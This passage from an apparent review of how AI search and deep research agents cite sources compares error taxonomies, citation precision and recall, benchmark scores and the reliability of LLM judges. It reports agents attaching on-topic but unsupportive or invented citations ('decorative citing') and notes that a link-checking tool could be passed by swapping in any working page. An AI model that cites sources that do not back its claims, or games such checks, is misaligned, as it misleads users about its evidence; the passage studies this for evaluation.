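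| No Evidence | A paper on organic materials in electronics cites an article about moths | 431 |
| Other | None | 18 |

The remaining 504 citations are correct. How some of the examples are classified depends heavily on the coding scheme. For example, the concrete study was one of many references attached to a single vague sentence, so Sarol and colleagues' annotators might well have labelled it "etiquette" or "irrelevant".

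The numbers in the table do not show how common each error is in published work, because people made most of the errors deliberately. VeriCite draws on two older datasets, SciCiteVal and QASPER. SciCiteVal already contained distorted citations, which Liu and colleagues assigned to the new categories. *RefVerifier* (2026) notes that these were controlled distortions, not mistakes that authors had made. QASPER contains questions and answers about language-processing papers, together with the passages that support the answers. Annotators turned an answer into a correct citation, distorted it according to one of the definitions, and recorded the change.

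Agreement was much higher than in the biomedical corpus, with a kappa of 0.763 for the SciCiteVal items and 0.634 for the QASPER items. But these figures come from only 15 and 49 citations, all of them distorted. The annotators also compared each claim with a short passage of evidence, whereas Sarol and colleagues' annotators had to search a full article. For QASPER, kappa measures how well a second person could identify the error the first had introduced. It is weak evidence of how often two people would agree on whether an ordinary citation is wrong.

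VeriCite also shows why evaluators should record an error's severity separately from its type. In one item, the passage gives 1,593 annotations for a new dataset and 1,315 for an older one, a difference of 278. The citation gives the difference as 300, and the annotators labelled this a numeric error. De Lacey and colleagues would probably have called it trivial. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose would also be a numeric error and could be dangerous, but Sarol and colleagues' scheme treats every misquoted number as minor.

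### Which errors suggest decoration

The easiest way for an agent to choose decorative citations is by topic, so its errors should include many sources that are unrelated to the claim, or that discuss the subject without supporting the claim. It might also cite several sources where one would do. Careless reading should produce a different mix of errors. An author who reports 23% as 32%, or extends a finding about breast cancer to all cancers, has probably seen the original figure or finding.

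Mogull interprets errors in medical papers similarly. Major errors may mean that authors did not read or understand the source, or sometimes that they wanted to mislead readers or inflate citation counts. Minor errors are more likely to come from carelessness. Sarol and colleagues also suggest that irrelevant citations could indicate padding or misconduct. Both studies infer these causes from the errors themselves, and neither asked authors why they had cited a source.

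The inference requires knowing how often each cause produces each type of error. An error of type *k* favours decoration over careless reading only if

P(*k*, given decorative citing) / P(*k*, given careless reading)

is greater than 1, and the audits do not measure either probability. Applied literally to the biomedical corpus, the inference would suggest that decoration is rampant. "Irrelevant", "not substantiate" and "etiquette" make up 73% of the errors there, while "misquote" and "oversimplify" make up 12%. However, "etiquette" partly records the annotators' own uncertainty. The order of priority also matters, because a citation that is both unsupported and misquoted counts only as unsupported.

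A technical fault can also make a cited source irrelevant. The article about moths received thousands of unrelated citations because of an error in the system that connects papers to their permanent identifiers. Language models make similar errors. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a biomedical agent that named the right trial and reported a roughly correct vaccine efficacy of about 91%, but gave the identifier of a study of eye disease. A rater who saw only the claim and the linked article would call the citation irrelevant, although the rest of the answer suggests that the agent had merely attached the wrong identifier.

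Conversely, decorative citing can look like careless reading. Suppose an agent writes from memory that a bird population fell by 60%, then cites a survey that reports 40%. The rater would record a wrong number, even though the agent never took the number from the survey. If a good search engine returns mostly pages that support what the model was going to write anyway, indiscriminate citing will produce few errors. The mix of errors can therefore help an evaluator decide which citations to investigate, but it can't establish why an agent cited them.

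### Errors that search agents add

The schemes for scientific papers assume that the source exists and that a rater can find it. Warren, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt matters*, dropped this assumption when they checked 254 citations from four early chatbots that answered questions about a urological condition. They checked whether the source was real and whether the information was there. In 101 cases neither was true, and in 28 the source was real but did not contain the information. In another 16, the link led to a different source from the one named, but that source contained the information. A scheme with a single category for "bad link" would miss this last group.

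A link that does not open may be invented, or it may have worked in the past. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish the two in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* by looking for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They call a dead link "stale" if the archive has a copy from any date and "hallucinated" if it has none. They exclude pages that refuse automated requests, because 99.7% of those they tested in a real browser were live.

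Distinguishing stale links from invented ones matters because they have different causes. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an outdated index. Four of OpenAI's older search models produced dead links with no archived copies at all. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but a real page would also count as invented if the archive had never saved it, which would push the rate up. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses the term "phantom citations" for sources that were once real and authoritative but that users can no longer open.

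An agent can also retrieve the right source but fail to cite it. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish "response failure", in which the retrieved documents don't support the answer, from "citation failure", in which they do but the model cites an incomplete or incorrect set. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date and cites documents 3 and 4 has answered correctly but cited document 3 instead of document 2 for the capital. To notice this error, a rater needs to see everything the agent retrieved.

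Citation errors may arise before the final answer is written. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. It compared each agent's output with its inputs and looked for four problems: statements unsupported by the inputs, reliance on notes that had no citation, statements that lost their citations, and statements that kept only some of the citations they needed. To check the method, two annotators from a pool of four independently labelled each of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.71. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports originated with the lead agent. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. Many faulty citations may therefore come from poor record-keeping between agents.

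Padding also takes a different form in AI answers. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. It attached two sources to the word "novel" and three to the title, but none to the answer, "three months". Such citations may be accurate, and they raise an answer's average score without helping the reader.

### A coding table for AI answers

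The table below combines these schemes. A rater gives every claim–citation pair one code, choosing the highest in the table if several fit, and then adds any marks that apply. Secondary citation is a mark because, as Mogull argues, it is separate from whether the claim is accurate.

| Name | Kind | When to use it | Earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Code | There is no sign that the source ever existed | Hallucinated link |
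| Unverifiable | Code | The source may be real, but the rater cannot obtain its text | None |
| Contradicted | Code | The source supports the opposite of the claim | Contradict; Opposite |
| Not substantiated | Code | The source is on the topic but contains no evidence for the claim | Not substantiate; Partial Evidence; No Evidence |
| Unrelated | Code | The source contains nothing relevant to the claim | Irrelevant; No Evidence |
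| Overstated | Code | The claim is broader, narrower or more certain than the evidence | Oversimplify; Over-Generalization; Over-Specific |
| Wrong detail | Code | A number, name, date or term differs from the source | Misquote; Numeric Error; Entity Error; Tortured Phrase |
| Supported | Code | The source contains evidence for the claim | Accurate; Correct |
| Dead link | Mark | The page no longer opens, but a saved copy exists | Stale link; phantom citation |
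| Supported elsewhere | Mark | The cited source fails, but another document the agent retrieved supports the claim | Citation failure |
| Secondary source | Mark | The source only repeats a finding from another work | Source error; Indirect |
| Padding | Mark | The citation adds nothing to the other sources for the claim, or follows words that need no source | Etiquette; inappropriate citation |

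To apply the codes consistently, raters should first split each sentence into single factual statements, which removes most cases of partial evidence. The sentence about body-mass index, for example, becomes a separate claim for each disease, and only some of those claims fail. If a claim depends on combining sources, as in the Kinshasa example, raters should grade the sources together and accept each one that supplies a necessary step. They should use "contradicted" when the source supports the opposite claim and "wrong detail" when replacing one value or name would correct the claim. They should not code a second source as padding if it independently confirms the claim.

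Raters also grade each error as major or minor, whatever its code. They exclude "unverifiable" pairs from the error rate and list claims that needed a citation but have none separately. Raters will probably still disagree about the boundary between "not substantiated" and "overstated", so an evaluator should report agreement both on the full set of codes and on whether the source supports the claim.

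### Coding a short answer

Suppose a user asks whether swifts are declining in their county and what the council is doing about it. An agent replies:

> Swift numbers in the county fell by 60% between 1995 and 2020 [1]. Swifts usually return to the same nest each year [2][3]. Since 2018, the council has paid for nest boxes on public buildings [4].

The answer and its sources are invented. It contains three claims and four claim–citation pairs, which a rater might code as follows:

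| Citation | What the rater finds | Code | Mark | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A county bird survey that gives a fall of 40% for the same years | Wrong detail | None | Major |
| 2 | A guide to feeding garden birds that does not mention swifts | Unrelated | Padding | Major |
| 3 | A page that no longer opens; the saved copy confirms the claim | Supported | Dead link | None |
| 4 | The council's page on rubbish collection; the agent also retrieved a press release about the nest boxes | Unrelated | Supported elsewhere | Major |

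Three of the four pairs are errors, although the agent had retrieved good evidence for two of its three claims. Citation 2 is the most suspicious, because another source already supported the sentence. Citation 4 has the same code, but the agent may have confused two documents from the same website. Citation 1 looks like careless copying, but it would look the same if the agent had written the 60% figure from memory.

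The rater can narrow down these explanations with the agent's log and a second run. If the press release entered the model's context just before the model wrote about the nest boxes, a linking mistake is more likely. For citation 1, the rater can edit the survey's figure, as in the Berlin example, then rerun the agent and see whether the 60% changes.

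## How often search agents' citations support their claims

The invented answer about swifts had three claims and four citations, and only one citation supported its claim. To turn grades like these into a score, an evaluator has to decide what to count. Published scores for search agents range from below 40% to above 90%, partly because evaluators count different things.

In most studies, the evaluator splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its cited sources, fetches the text of those sources and grades whether the text supports the claim.

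### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two scores for cited answers:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

In the swift answer, one of the three statements that need a source has support, so recall is 33%. One of the four citations supports its statement, so precision is 25%. If the agent deleted the three bad links, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 33%. If it attached every page it had retrieved to every sentence, recall would rise to 67%, because one of those pages, the press release about the nest boxes, supports a second statement, but most of the new citations would be irrelevant. Some evaluators therefore combine the two scores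 into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 29% here.

Liu, Zhang and Liang count a citation that supports only part of a sentence as correct if the sentence's citations together support all of it. In their example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites a separate source for each benefit, so both citations are correct. Their rules also require a source for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic".

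The audits of scientific papers measured only precision. The average error rate of 16.9% in medicine corresponds to a precision of about 83%.

### Early measurements

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations, and paid 34 people to grade the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and precision from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

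Bing Chat's high precision came partly from copying. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution from the pages it had found, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) automated the procedure for medical questions in a system called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source in the answer. A statement passed if any source supported it, so misplaced links did not lower the score. Even so, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*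 (2025), covered seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. It reported almost the same figures for the newer GPT-4o with web search.

Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. In a sample that a doctor checked, answers contained about five statements each. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only about one answer in six would be fully supported (0.7⁵ = 0.17), but more than half were. A score based on thousands of statements from a few dozen answers is therefore less certain than the number of statements suggests.

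### Working links to relevant pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared 14 models on 130 research questions. They gave each model the same web search tools and told it to write a report with citations in a fixed format. A program then extracted the citations and fetched the pages. Each claim–citation pair went through three pass-or-fail checks:

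- whether the link opened
- whether the page was on the same topic as the claim
- whether the page supported the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim

An LLM judge performed the second and third checks. A claim failed the third check if the page contradicted it or did not contain the information, or if the judge was uncertain.

| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | On topic | Supported |
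|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
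| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81–96% of cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The three open-source models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) often failed to produce a report with citations.

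Onweller and colleagues suggest that models cite less accurately when they cite more, because OpenAI's models cited the most and had support rates of only 39–59%. A comparison of three companies is weak evidence for this, since their models differ in many other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23 points higher than its successor, Opus 4.6, so a newer model from the same company is not necessarily better on this test.

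The sample was probably smaller than 130 questions per model. Every percentage in the table's first column is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions. If each model answered 30 questions, Pixtral Large's support rate comes from just five reports.

### More searching, less support

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

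| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has to combine more passages is more likely to mix up their contents.

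The results at 2 calls may come from very few citations. The smallest samples that could produce these percentages are 14 pairs for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude. The actual samples may be multiples of these, but if Claude's 80% is 4 out of 5 or 8 out of 10, its whole decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is harder to attribute to chance, but it was uneven. Its rate fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and 20 between 100 and 150, but only 9 between 10 and 100, where overload should also have been building up.

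### What the method could do to the scores

Onweller and colleagues cut each page's text to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before checking its topic. They describe this cut only for the topic check. If the support check used the same shortened text, the judge would have rejected accurate citations whose evidence came later in the page. For example, if 85% of an agent's citations were supported but the evidence for 35% of those came after the cut, the measured rate would be 0.85 × 0.65, or 55%, which is typical of the commercial models in the table.

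Onweller and colleagues' program also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models only sometimes use one link for several sentences. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and a link at the end that supports only the last one. Liu, Zhang and Liang would report a precision of 100%, because the one citation supports its sentence, and a recall of 25%, because one statement in four is supported. Onweller and colleagues would count four pairs, with a support rate of 25%. Their support rate therefore falls when citations are missing as well as when they are wrong.

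Both choices could lower the support score without affecting the topic score much, because the first 800 words usually show what a page is about and neighbouring sentences usually share a topic. Even an agent that cited accurately could therefore show a gap between the two scores. The choices could also exaggerate the effect of tool calls if agents that search more write longer passages between links or cite longer documents.

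The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. Uncertain cases were counted as failures, so an overcautious judge would have lowered every score. The 39–77% range is therefore weak evidence of how often the models' citations were actually wrong. The differences between models are somewhat more reliable because all of them were given the same test, but a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph would still lose more points than one that cites every sentence.

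### Why other benchmarks report different scores

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that citations supported their claims much more often. The benchmark has 100 research tasks written by experts, half in English and half in Chinese, and it supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. Of the 16 systems tested in spring 2025, 13 had a citation accuracy of 78–94%. Perplexity's deep research agent reached 90%, Google's 81% and OpenAI's 78%. Two Perplexity models that were not deep research agents scored lowest, at 39% and 49%.

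Citation accuracy here is a form of precision, the share of statement-link pairs in which the linked page supports the statement. An LLM judge extracts the pairs, removes duplicates and decides whether each page contains enough evidence for its statement. The benchmark calculates accuracy for each task and averages it over all tasks. A report without any citations scores zero. Unsourced claims aren't counted, so a report with one good citation and fifty unsourced claims scores 100%.

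Du and colleagues also report the average number of supported citations per task, which ranged from about 4 for GPT-4.1 mini to 111 for Google's deep research agent. This count tends to be higher for longer reports, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) recommends publishing it alongside report length.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between these scores and those of Onweller and colleagues. Onweller and colleagues automatically paired each link with every uncited sentence before it, while Du and colleagues paired it with the statements their judge extracted for it. Many of the systems Du and colleagues tested were finished products with their own ways of attaching citations, whereas Onweller and colleagues ran every model in one agent of their own design. Onweller and colleagues also added some questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding information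 that is hard to locate on the web. The studies used different graders as well. Du and colleagues compared theirs with human verdicts on 100 pairs, and it agreed on 96% of the supported pairs and 92% of the unsupported ones. This makes their scores better documented, although the sample is small. Their scores are also a year older, but with so many differences between the studies, the lower scores from 2026 do not show that citations have become worse.

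An agent can score close to zero because of how a measure defines good citation. *DREAM* (2026) combines several aspects of citing into a measure called citation integrity. An open-source agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.78 out of 100 on it, mainly because the agent rarely attached claims to specific sources. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, which required citations, the cited pages supported 54% of the same model's claims.

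*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, has a "citation quality" score based on criteria about citing primary sources. Experts wrote an average of 4.8 of these for each of 100 tasks, as part of a longer list of criteria. The judge decides whether the report as a whole meets each criterion, and some criteria carry more weight than others, so a score of 65% would not mean that 65% of citations were supported. An agent could earn these points by citing a company filing that it misreads, or miss them by accurately citing a newspaper's summary of the filing. Perplexity's agent came first in every category, but the company had taken the tasks from its users' requests and helped to design the criteria.

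| Study | What counts as a success | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | A citation supports its sentence, alone or with others | People | 64–90% |
| Wu and colleagues | Any source in the answer supports the statement | GPT-4 | About 70% for GPT-4 with web search |
| Du and colleagues | The linked page supports the statement extracted with it | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78–94% for 13 of 16 systems |
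| Onweller and colleagues | The linked page supports the sentence, including uncited sentences before the link | LLM judge | 39–77% for commercial models |
| *DRACO* | The report meets expert criteria for citing primary sources | Gemini 3 Pro | Not a support rate |

Later work has not settled on a single definition. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) uses the two citation measures of Du and colleagues. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. The newest models in the table date from early 2026 and have since been replaced, so these scores should not be read as estimates for current agents.

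### Sources that do not exist

Invented sources need a separate count, because software can detect many of them without assessing a page's content. Rao and colleagues tested the links in ten commercial systems' answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links did not open, and 3–13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, which suggests those pages never existed.

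Of the deep research agents' links, 10.7% had no archived copy, compared with 4.8% for simpler search models. This difference comes from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the search models.

Rao and colleagues could not open 18.5% of the links cited by Google's agent, and Du and colleagues found that 81.4% of its citations were accurate. If both figures described the same links at the same time, nearly every page that opened would have supported its claim, since dead links cannot support claims. More likely, some pages disappeared between the two studies, or the accuracy figure leaves out pages the judge could not read.

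In another experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their own answers. The share of links confirmed broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify a further 10–20% of links, though most of those the team sampled led to real pages. Broken links therefore seem fairly easy to fix. But the tool checks only whether a page exists, so an agent could pass by replacing an invented link with any working page on the same topic.

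Invented references have also become more common in scientific papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references whose titles matched no existing publication. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference in 2023. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

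CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. In one paper on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references checked were invented. Each invented reference matched the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

The timing fits the spread of language models, but Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause. They also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes. Practical Neurology points out that they excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many invented references they missed. The true number may be much higher. Even so, invented references appear to be far rarer in journals than real references that do not support the claim, which make up about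 8% of quotations in medicine.

### What the gap between "on topic" and "supported" shows

Decorative citing would produce the pattern that Onweller and colleagues found, because an agent that picks sources by topic will cite relevant pages whether or not they support the claim. Overload and careless synthesis would produce the same pattern, because an agent can confuse two of its sources or merge their findings into a sentence that neither supports.

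The mix of error types could help distinguish between these explanations, but Onweller and colleagues gave contradicted, missing and uncertain evidence the same failing grade, so we cannot tell from their scores which was most common.

A support rate also leaves out how selective the agent was. It measures how often a page supports the claim, given that the agent cited it. The definition of decoration compares how likely the agent is to cite a page that supports the claim with how likely it is to cite one that does not. Suppose two agents each retrieve 100 pages on the right topic, one for each of 100 claims:

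| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that support the claim | 50 | 10 |
| How many of these the agent cites | 50 | 9 |
| Pages that do not support the claim | 50 | 90 |
| How many of these the agent cites | 50 | 9 |
| Citation precision | 50 / 100 = 50% | 9 / 18 = 50% |
| Difference in the probability of citing | 100% − 100% = 0 | 90% − 10% = 80 points |

An agent that cites every page it finds, whether or not the page supports the claim, can have the same citation precision as a highly selective agent with poor search results. An evaluator can tell them apart only by also grading the pages that each agent retrieved but did not cite.

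## How far an automated judge can be trusted to check support

Few evaluators can pay people to grade every page an agent cited, let alone the pages it didn't cite, so most use an LLM judge. The support rate they publish reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's.

### Finding the passage and judging it

An automatic check involves finding the part of the source that bears on the claim, then deciding whether that part supports it. A short web page may fit whole in the judge's context. Many systems split a long article into sentences or passages, score each for similarity to the claim, and give the judge only the top few.

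A search that compares words can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words. The claim "swift numbers fell by 60%" shares only the word "by" with "the breeding population of *Apus apus* shrank by three-fifths". Systems can instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but texts on the same topic have similar embeddings even if they disagree. *ResearchQA* (2026) describes a similar problem in checking whether a quote appears in a paper. Exact matching fails when the text extracted from a PDF is garbled, while embedding similarity accepts invented quotes on the right topic.

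In the second step, a lenient judge mistakes a shared topic for support. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, found that a small model labelled 87% of claims as supported before being trained for the task. One claim was that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months of age. The cited abstract was about sudden infant death but gave neither figure.

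A judge that is too strict rejects claims that the source supports in different words. One citation in VeriCite, a dataset of mostly deliberate errors, mentions a collection of "user questions". The source describes training data for an "intent classifier", a program that works out what users want. The annotators accepted the citation because such a program needs user questions to learn from, but five of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested marked it as an error.

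Mistakes in the first step usually make a good citation look bad, because the supporting passage never reaches the judge. They can also hide an error if the missing passage contradicts the claim.

### GPT-4 in early 2024

Sarol and colleagues tested both steps on their biomedical citations. Their search program ranked the sentences of each cited article, and its top 20 included only 53–55% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. Some of the other sentences it chose may have served just as well, since the annotators themselves often marked different sentences for the same claim.

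For the second step, GPT-4 received the top five sentences, which included less than a third of the marked evidence. It then labelled each citation accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant. Sarol and colleagues scored each label by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of citations given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of citations deserving the label that receive it:

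F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 20 of 100 citations are inaccurate, and a judge flags 10 citations, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 0.53. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case.

GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.80 for accurate citations, 0.48 for irrelevant ones and 0.09 for inaccurate ones. The 0.80 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.78 that a program would get by calling every citation accurate, since about 64% of the citations in the corpus counted as accurate.

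GPT-4's score of 0.09 is partly due to the labels, because almost half of the "inaccurate" citations were ambiguous groups of references labelled "etiquette". But a judge that missed all of these and caught every other inaccurate citation would still have scored about 0.70, so GPT-4 must have missed nearly all the clearer errors too.

A smaller model trained on the corpus did better on inaccurate citations, with an F1 of 0.43. Giving it the evidence that annotators had marked raised this to 0.52, so better searching would have helped somewhat. The same change raised F1 on irrelevant citations from 0.42 to 0.93, but this overstates the benefit. Annotators had marked no evidence for those citations, so the model could probably recognize them from the lack of evidence alone.

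### Eight recent models on VeriCite

Models have improved greatly since then. Liu and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each citation in VeriCite with a passage from the source, and asked them to choose "Correct" or one of nine types of error. Seven did this both with and without "thinking", a mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows average F1 scores for those seven, and the range for all eight with thinking.

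| Label | Citations | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Range with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | 431 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Correct | 504 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Numeric Error | 85 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | 92 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity Error | 116 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured Phrase | 47 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Over-Generalization | 74 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.28–0.53 |
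| Over-Specific | 61 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial Evidence | 25 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | 18 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.06 |

The models were good at recognizing when a passage had no evidence for a claim, but poor at recognizing when it supported only part of the claim or a narrower one. The mix of error types may help reveal decorative citing, but given these scores, an automated judge's counts of partial and narrower support seem too unreliable to use without human checking.

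Some low scores come from errors that the models detected but accepted. In the item where the source implies 278 additional annotations and the citation gives 300, Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated 278 but accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Another model treated "device learning", written in place of "machine learning", as a minor typo. A human auditor might well have accepted these errors too, so these cases are partly disagreements about how strict to be.

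Reasoning raised macro-F1, the average F1 across the ten labels, by 13.0 percentage points. The gain was 1.4 points when Liu and colleagues merged the nine error types into one, leaving a choice between correct and incorrect. Replacing a wrong error label with the right one improves the ten-label score but not the two-label score. A model only has to detect a mismatch to decide that a citation is wrong, but to label the error it also has to work out whether the claim is too broad, too narrow or only partly covered, and reasoning helps with that comparison.

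The scoring widens the gap in two ways. Without reasoning, the models already averaged 93.3% on the yes-or-no decision, which left little room for improvement. Macro-F1 also gives each label equal weight, so progress on the 61 "Over-Specific" citations counts as much as progress on the 504 correct ones.

However, the published scores are not quite consistent. The yes-or-no score is the average of two F1 scores, one for "Correct" and one for all errors combined. If F1 for "Correct" is 0.82, the average cannot exceed 91%, yet Liu and colleagues report 94.5% with reasoning. F1 for "Correct", which depends only on the yes-or-no decision, rose by 7 points with reasoning, so the figure of 1.4 may understate the benefit. Even 7 points, though, is less than the gain for most types of error.

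VeriCite is also easier than checking citations in practice. It supplies the right passage, so the judge skips the search, in which Sarol and colleagues missed nearly half of the evidence. Most of the citation errors in VeriCite were introduced deliberately, and 431 of the 949 are in the easiest category, "No Evidence". Most unsupported citations by search agents, however, lead to pages on the right topic.

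### Citations from real journals

An automated judge's accuracy can vary greatly with the test material. Huang and colleagues gave four general-purpose models from 2025 two sets of citations to label as supported, contradicted or lacking information. One was SciFact, a dataset in which researchers had rewritten citation sentences as single claims to check against abstracts. The other contained 222 of the citations that Smith and Cumberledge had audited in leading journals. Given only the abstracts as evidence, the models had a macro-F1 of 75–85% on SciFact and 33–37% on the journal citations.

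If three-quarters of the journal citations were supported, as in the original audit, a program that labelled all of them "supported" would have a macro-F1 of about 29%. The models scored only slightly higher, and their F1 for "contradicted" was just 12–17%.

Some of the models' apparent errors came from the evidence and labels. Smith and Cumberledge had compared each citation with the full article, so a model that sees only an abstract may be right to answer that the information is missing. Huang and colleagues also used "contradicted" for citations that the source partly supports, which many people would label differently. These problems would affect newer models too.

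One model, Qwen-Plus, did worse when given entire articles than when given the abstract and ten selected sentences. Its macro-F1 fell from 38% to 35%, and its F1 for "contradicted" fell from 19% to 11%. Better search methods raised the macro-F1 to 42–43%, and a small model trained on similar examples reached 51%. Even 51% is too low for a judge to check journal citations unsupervised.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

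F1 does not show which way a judge errs. Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), using the method of Onweller and colleagues. They generated one long report on 25 topics and introduced errors into about 60% of its claims. Only 18.4% of the 624 resulting claim–citation pairs were supported.

The judges caught most of the altered claims, from about 86% for the subtlest changes to nearly 100% for simple negations. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the supported citations. The next table compares two judges with similar F1 scores for supported citations. The third row is calculated from the published figures, and the last row applies both error rates to a hypothetical agent whose citations support their claims 80% of the time.

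| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for supported citations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Supported citations rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported citations accepted | About 14% | About 2% |
| Support rate reported for the agent | 68% | 43% |

The same agent could therefore appear fairly reliable or wrong more often than right, depending on the judge. Paying more would not necessarily help. Leung and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in F1 for support between the cheapest judge and the most expensive, which cost 49 times as much. Their error rates come from a single report designed to be difficult, so they may not apply elsewhere. Similar strictness may have lowered the support rates that Onweller and colleagues reported.

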